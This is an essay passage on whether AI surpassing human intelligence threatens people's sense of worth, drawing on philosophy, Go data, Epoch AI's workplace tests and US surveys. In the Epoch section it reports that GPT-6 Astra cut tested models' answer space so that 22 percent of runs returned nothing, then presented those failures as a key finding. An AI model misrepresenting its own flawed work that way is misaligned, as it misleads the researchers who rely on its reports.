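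This is a serious but hasty objection to the hopeful half of Cowen and Balwit's essay. Most surgeons know of a better surgeon, but they go on healing people because the better one is busy and their patients would otherwise wait. Being surpassed takes away a person's contribution only when the superior worker is also cheap and plentiful enough to do all the work. AI may well reach that point in writing memos. It is less clear that it will in looking after a frightened patient, who may partly want the company of another person. Much of the work that gives people purpose, such as raising their own children, has also never been assigned to whoever would do it best.

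### Janack on smartness and reason

The philosopher Marianne Janack replied to Cowen and Balwit in November 2026. She argues that their essay treats rationality as smartness, whereas in the humanist tradition it means acting for reasons and governing oneself. Smartness in her sense is the ability to get answers, and one mind can be better at it than another. Governing oneself includes deciding which questions are worth asking and which desires to act on, and a person who gets answers quickly can still be very bad at it.

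Janack then applies the distinction to the essay's own advice. Cowen and Balwit want people to reconsider what they value as machines become cleverer. Janack argues that doing so is itself a human act, and a clear case of reason as the humanists understood it. If she is right, people would still have the capacity that gave them their dignity, and they would use it to come through the crisis.

Janack disputes the first premise as applied to AI. AI may end the human lead in smartness, but in her view human standing never rested on smartness. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) recalls putting a similar challenge to the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023. She asked how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". Vallor's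 version depends on machines lacking these capacities, so it would not apply to a machine that acquired them.

Janack's version is harder for AI to undermine, because a person who governs her own life does so no less when another being does the same. People disagree about what current systems can do. Nathan Schneider, in *Humanity without superiority*, thinks they already seem able to form intentions and to change their behaviour through moral reasoning. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on human and artificial intelligence, reserves moral agency for humans. Janack's argument can hold in either case, provided that standing depends on governing oneself and not on being the only creature that does.

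Cowen and Balwit could accept most of this. One of the questions Rainie quoted from their essay was "What exactly is special about our minds?", and Janack offers an answer. Balwit's career advice, which stresses character and setting goals, is already close to that answer. Their forecast requires only that many people have treated smartness as the basis of human worth, even if it isn't, and Janack seems to imply that many have by complaining that this is a mistake. Cowen and Balwit would have to give up any suggestion that humanity as a whole makes the mistake. Janack sees the crisis as affecting people who have confused being clever with being rational, and a better understanding of reason as part of the cure.

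People can still lose self-government by no longer exercising it. Conti, who teaches political philosophy, has found students relying on AI for questions that he thinks nobody can answer for them, such as how much liberty is worth giving up for equality. He calls this "moral surrender". On the humanist view, the students' standing would suffer even if the model gave poor answers, because the harm comes from handing over the decision. That harm also affects people who never took pride in their intellect and so were supposed to escape the identity crisis.

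### Is there one scale to fall down?

Anyone who calls humans the smartest beings they know of assumes that minds can be ranked by intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, reject that assumption. The linear model of intelligence places every mind, at least roughly, on a single scale, with AI rising from below the human level to above it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are vast numbers of possible goals and environments, a mind can do well with some and badly with others, and nobody has a neutral way to decide how much each should count.

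Klowden and Tao wrote in March 2026 that an AI system could assert that all odd numbers are prime, although 9 is 3 times 3, an error that teachers train out of mathematicians early. Yet the same system could solve a complex problem more accurately than human experts. Whether it ranks above a mathematician depends on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system scores 95 out of 100 on hard problems and 40 on elementary facts, while a mathematician scores 60 and 99. If the two tests count equally, the mathematician wins by 79.5 to 67.5. If the hard problems make up 80 percent of the total, the system wins by 84 to 67.8.

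Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind with an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses a strange intelligence. They argue that an error no human would make, such as an image classifier mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, doesn't by itself show that the system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Humans fall for optical illusions, and those mistakes might look just as ridiculous to a creature immune to them. By the same reasoning, a machine's high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has the range of abilities that people with that score usually have.

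If they are right, "AI is now smarter than us" has no precise meaning, and the second premise of the argument from intelligence looks doubtful. But the ranking of two minds depends on how abilities are weighted only when each mind is better at something. If a later system scores 98 on the hard problems and 100 on the elementary facts, it beats the mathematician on both and ranks first under any weighting. AI has been moving in this direction in mathematics. Within months of Klowden and Tao's paper, Conti reported that GPT 5.6 had solved what was arguably the most important open problem in statistics.

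Chilson and Schwitzgebel can answer that people will probably always lead at something, because human bodies and brains are so different from machines. Their current examples are reading everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity. They are likely right for some time, but this gives most intellectuals no comfort, because people do not judge themselves on an average of everything a mind can do. Hardly anyone minds that bats are better at sonar or that calculators are better at arithmetic, but a historian who loses her lead in history will not be consoled by her manual dexterity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves allow that machines may become extremely proficient at the kinds of task in which graduate students and professors have taken pride.

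Conti's own experience suggests that AI can hurt a person's self-image without being clearly ahead. He gave Claude some primary sources for an article he was planning and nudged it in the direction he had in mind. Within minutes it had come close to the conclusions he intended to argue. He found this "phenomenally deflating" and wondered what he still had to offer, though he also thought that Claude could not yet write top-level papers. Balwit, too, felt humbled by Claude while still considering herself the better writer. These are only two cases, so they prove little about people in general.

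The criticism of the linear model is more useful against what a deflated person might conclude next. Someone who has watched a machine do her best work in four minutes may decide that she is a lesser mind. She can reasonably conclude that she has a strong competitor at that work, and perhaps that she should worry about her income. But the conclusion that she is a lesser mind holds only if minds can be ranked on the single scale that Chilson and Schwitzgebel say doesn't exist, or if the machine is better at so many things that the scale no longer matters.

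### Worth without ability

Janack rejects smartness as the basis of standing but replaces it with self-government. A more radical reply is to deny that standing rests on any distinguishing feature, and to stop searching for one that machines cannot match. Schneider is tired of hearing that intention, morality or worship is what really sets humans apart. He thinks any such feature may turn out to be shared, as language has. Klowden and Tao similarly warn about a "god of the gaps", the old habit of finding God in whatever science had not yet explained, which left God a smaller role after each advance.

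In Schneider's example from Darwin's century, English parsons interested in natural history wrote popular books that presented the intricacy of plants and animals as proof of God's handiwork. When Darwin explained the intricacy another way, many readers lost their faith, while Christians elsewhere who had never adopted the parsons' argument had little trouble. Schneider therefore recommends not basing human value on any kind of superiority. He writes that people have value because they have value to themselves, and that this would remain true even if machines surpassed them in everything. This view will not persuade anyone who wants a reason why people matter, but it has the advantage that advances in AI cannot refute it.

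Christians and Jews have an older reason for the same conclusion, which is that God created people in his image. According to the Vatican's note, a person's worth therefore does not depend on skills, cognitive achievements or success. On this view an unconscious patient has full worth, and would still have it whatever machines learned to do. The Vatican's case is less secure where it also argues from ability, for example that AI cannot currently replicate moral discernment. The note also calls intelligence an essential aspect of how people bear God's image, so ability is not entirely irrelevant to the religious argument.

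None of this shows how people will feel. A believer can be sure that God values her and still be miserable when a model does her job better than she can. *AI as Liberation*, an optimistic essay in the religious magazine First Things, predicts that AI will turn people back towards faith, but it also describes young doctors and lawyers who measure themselves by their accomplishments, and acknowledges that high achievers may lose some of their prestige. If they believe the doctrine, it offers them a way out of the crisis.

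## How people react when machines surpass them

Cowen and Balwit predict an identity crisis on the premise that machines are about to outthink people. As of late 2026, that premise holds for research mathematics, but not yet for an ordinary week's work in a research office.

### Where machines lead and where they don't

In November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed its AI's proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside the atomic nucleus. They affirmed the version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*. OpenAI had not yet released the written version, which runs to 1,147 pages. Outsiders could therefore know that the result was right before they had a chance to understand why, an extreme case of the split between proofs and thinking that Klowden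 and Tao described in March. GPT-6 Astra scores 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Probably no single mathematician could match that, because the problems come from so many specialities.

Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, has also tried to automate its own jobs. In February its senior researcher Anson Ho tried AI on his own tasks, and it failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how Epoch widened the test in October to six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the output by the standard they apply to colleagues. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of that standard on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch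 would have rejected or revised every piece.

The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that took judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

In a November round that included newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) still found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

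A model can do most of a task well and still fail by this standard, so the change may feel abrupt. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as models reach the standard on each. An Epoch designer will therefore probably experience the future Cowen and Balwit describe as a gradual loss of duties. She may never know which day a machine became cleverer than she is, and there may be no such day if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about ranking minds.

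Balwit's forecast that Claude would come to write better than she does is harder to judge. Ten months after she made it, Rinehart (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Getting AGI-Pilled*, quoted a journalist at The Economist who found AI prose better than that of many students but usually not nearly as good as that of professionals. Rinehart agreed that it lacked an author's voice. These are two readers' opinions, and they predate the models that Epoch tested. Voice matters less in Balwit's memos than in an essay, but picking out the key findings matters a great deal, and the November models were still poor at it. Her forecast has probably come true for routine documents, but there is little sign yet that it has for those that depend on knowing what is important.

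Even if a model wrote better than Balwit, readers might not give it credit. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, found that people persistently devalue creative writing when they know that AI generated it. This fits Cowen's expectation that audiences will keep caring whether a human made a work. The finding is more reassuring for novelists than for people who write talking points, since hardly anyone asks who drafted those.

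### The AI Effect

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, two psychologists at Stanford, provide some of the most direct evidence on how people react when machines surpass them. They became interested when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was beating the world's top players. They thought people discussing these victories often seemed defensive and kept turning to what AI could not yet do. Santoro and Monin (2023) tested this reaction in five studies with 5,111 participants.

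They began with a list of 20 human attributes, which Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, gives in full. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as holding beliefs, being moral, having a sense of humour and feeling love. When 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each one, their ratings supported the division.

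In the main experiment, about 800 people read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article about the remarkable attributes of trees, with half in each group. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human ones as more essential than the others did. Santoro and Monin called this the AI Effect. In further studies they considered whether it came merely from thinking of a non-human thing in human terms, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. Monin says the effect appeared every time they mentioned advances in AI, even when participants read no article.

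Participants did not downgrade the attributes they share with AI, although Santoro and Monin had also predicted that they would. Those who had just read about clever machines considered logic as essential to being human as the others did.

These ratings measure beliefs about humanity, which a person can change without distress. They support the hopeful half of Cowen and Balwit's essay better than the gloomy half, because people responded to a threat by giving more weight to something else they had. But the failed prediction means the crisis may still occur, since someone who still thinks logic is essential to being human can mind losing to a machine at it.

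The participants may not have felt outclassed. The 200 raters considered humans more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, including computation, although the gap was small on the shared ones. The experiments also took place in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In a summary for SPSP, a professional society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who routinely use these tools still feel threatened, and whether everyone will eventually get used to AI's advances. Their experiments show how people respond to reading that machines are catching up, whereas Balwit was describing the experience of watching a machine do her own work.

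Falling back on feelings and character also works only while machines seem to lack them. In a later set of experiments, *AI-induced dehumanization*, people who encountered AI with social and emotional abilities attributed a humanlike mind to it, and then judged actual people to be less human. The London School of Economics reports that participants who had seen robots display emotional behaviour, such as dancing, were more likely to support replacing workers' meals with shakes or housing them in capsule dormitories. It also reports that others who had encountered emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating employees. When the robots had extreme abilities that no human has, participants instead saw people as more human.

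These experiments measure how people judge and treat one another, so they do not repeat Santoro and Monin's, but the findings fit together fairly well. A system that produces a thousand pages of physics is obviously unlike a person and may make human warmth stand out, while a chatbot that jokes and consoles blurs the difference. If so, some of the loss of standing will fall on call-centre staff and warehouse workers whom others come to treat worse, even if those workers have no identity crisis themselves.

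### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have lived with superior machines for longer than people in almost any other profession. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. When Lee retired in November 2019, at 36, he told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". One of the greatest players alive gave up the game because being the best human no longer seemed enough, and a clearer example of the predicted crisis is unlikely to turn up.

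Professional Go players who kept competing after machines surpassed them got better. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of each move by comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of the professionals' moves rose significantly once superhuman programs appeared. They also played moves that nobody had tried before more often, and these moves were more likely to be good than earlier new moves had been.

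This evidence about behaviour counts against the idea that people stop striving once they cannot win. It is much weaker evidence about morale, because anyone who quit in despair, as Lee Sedol did, stopped adding moves to the data, and a player can improve every year while enjoying the game less.

Paid work differs from Go in ways that mostly make the outlook worse. Go tournaments exclude programs, so professionals still earn their living by beating other people, but an employer who wants a memo is free to use a model. A Go program can only play Go, whereas a model that can draft a memo can also draft a contract, so a displaced writer has fewer other jobs to move into. Work also matters to many more people than Go does. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), 70 percent of American workers say paid work is extremely or very important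 to their sense of meaning and purpose, and 64 percent say the same about their personal identity.

The example of Go may make the threat to people's sense of worth look larger than it is, because a champion's whole aim is to be the best. Most surgeons and accountants already know of someone better at their job and live with it.

### What experts and the public expect

In his response to the essay, Rainie pointed readers to Santoro and Monin's work and to *Being Human in 2035*. For that report, his centre at Elon University in North Carolina asked technology experts for their views between 27 December 2024 and 1 February 2025, more than three months before the essay came out. It received 301 sets of answers to its numerical questions and nearly 200 essays. The sample was not random, and the centre calls the exercise non-scientific, so the percentages apply only to these respondents.

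In Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*, half of the experts expected AI to change the essence of being human by 2035, for better and for worse in fairly equal measure. Another 23 percent expected change mostly for the worse, 16 percent mostly for the better, and 6 percent little or no change.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025) also reports what experts expected for 12 separate traits. On identity, meaning and purpose, 39 percent expected more negative than positive change and 18 percent expected the reverse. On people's confidence in their native abilities, the figures were 48 and 16 percent. The centre lists both among the traits for which most of its experts foresaw mainly negative change, but neither 39 nor 48 percent is a majority. The experts were more hopeful about curiosity, where 42 percent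 expected mostly positive change and 29 percent mostly negative.

These answers support Cowen and Balwit's claim that identity is at risk, but they are weak evidence for the reason the two give. The centre asked how a "Humanity-Plus-AI future" would compare with life before people had advanced AI tools. That question covers dependence, distraction and artificial companions as well as being outthought. Much of the worry about confidence, for instance, was that people would overestimate AI's ability to make choices and stop trusting their own judgement, which could happen even if AI were mediocre.

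The experts' concerns could have little to do with wounded pride. In one of the essays, Raad (2025), a technology executive, expected AI to resemble the smartphone, which changed people's habits but not what they essentially are. She feared that people would lose the ability to write and analyse through lack of practice.

The public was gloomier when the centre put the same questions to 1,005 US adults in July 2025. Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* reports that 42 percent expected mostly negative effects on identity, meaning and purpose, while 9 percent expected mostly positive ones. The split was 55 percent to 9 for social and emotional intelligence, and 49 to 8 for empathy and moral judgement. Rainie observed that this challenges the usual notion that soft skills will save people once machines match their other abilities. The results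 also complicate the AI Effect, because the qualities people fall back on when they read about AI are among those they expect it to erode. Balwit's advice to cultivate kindness faces the same difficulty.

### What people say about themselves

A survey from May 2026 shows a wide gap between people's worry about humanity and their personal distress. For *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed 1,505 US adults, 1,163 of whom used language models. Of all respondents, 64 percent agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose and meaning by replacing them in most tasks. The other 36 percent agreed instead that AI will let people find greater purpose by freeing them from routine tasks. Because the two shares add up to 100 percent, the results don't show how many people expected neither.

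The users' answers about their own feelings were much more positive. Only 7 percent said they feel obsolete always or very often when they think about AI, and 5 percent said useless, while 45 percent said curious and 32 percent said smart. Thirty-seven percent said AI had improved their self-confidence, and 7 percent said AI had reduced it.

Yet 56 percent of the same users think that AI models are smarter than they are, up from 49 percent in early 2025. Even if everyone who often feels obsolete belongs to that 56 percent, seven out of eight people in the group do not often feel obsolete. They accept the essay's premise about their own minds, but few of them report the reaction that Cowen and Balwit predicted.

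This is the best evidence so far against a general identity crisis, but it has limits. Someone who feels obsolete once a week would probably not have chosen "very often". People whom AI upsets may avoid it, and so would not be among the users. Many respondents had also never watched a model do their job, since 55 percent of ChatGPT users in the survey used it strictly for personal purposes. A crisis among lawyers and professional writers could be severe and barely move a national average. Cowen and Balwit were also making a forecast, which a survey taken a year later can't refute.

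Users did admit to some discomfort, mostly about their own conduct. About half said they felt lazy or took shortcuts at least sometimes when using AI, 39 percent sometimes felt they were cheating, and 39 percent said they were becoming too dependent on it for answers. These concerns are closer to Conti's worry about students who hand over their judgement than to how humbled Balwit felt at seeing her skill outdone.

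The distress may come later, from AI's effect on jobs. In the centre's survey on work, published in October 2026, 83 percent of adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and 65 percent agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. Those who had used a language model in the previous week were only a little less worried, at 80 and 61 percent. But half of workers were highly confident they could adapt their skills to their current job. As in May, people were more worried about workers in general than about themselves.

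People who do feel threatened may also turn against other people. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes research by Waytz and colleagues in which participants who feared automation were more likely to support punitive immigration policies and to blame immigrants for cultural decay. In one study, people who imagined losing their job to a robot were more likely to decide that immigrant workers should lose their jobs first. A poll that asks people whether they feel useless will miss those who blame others instead.
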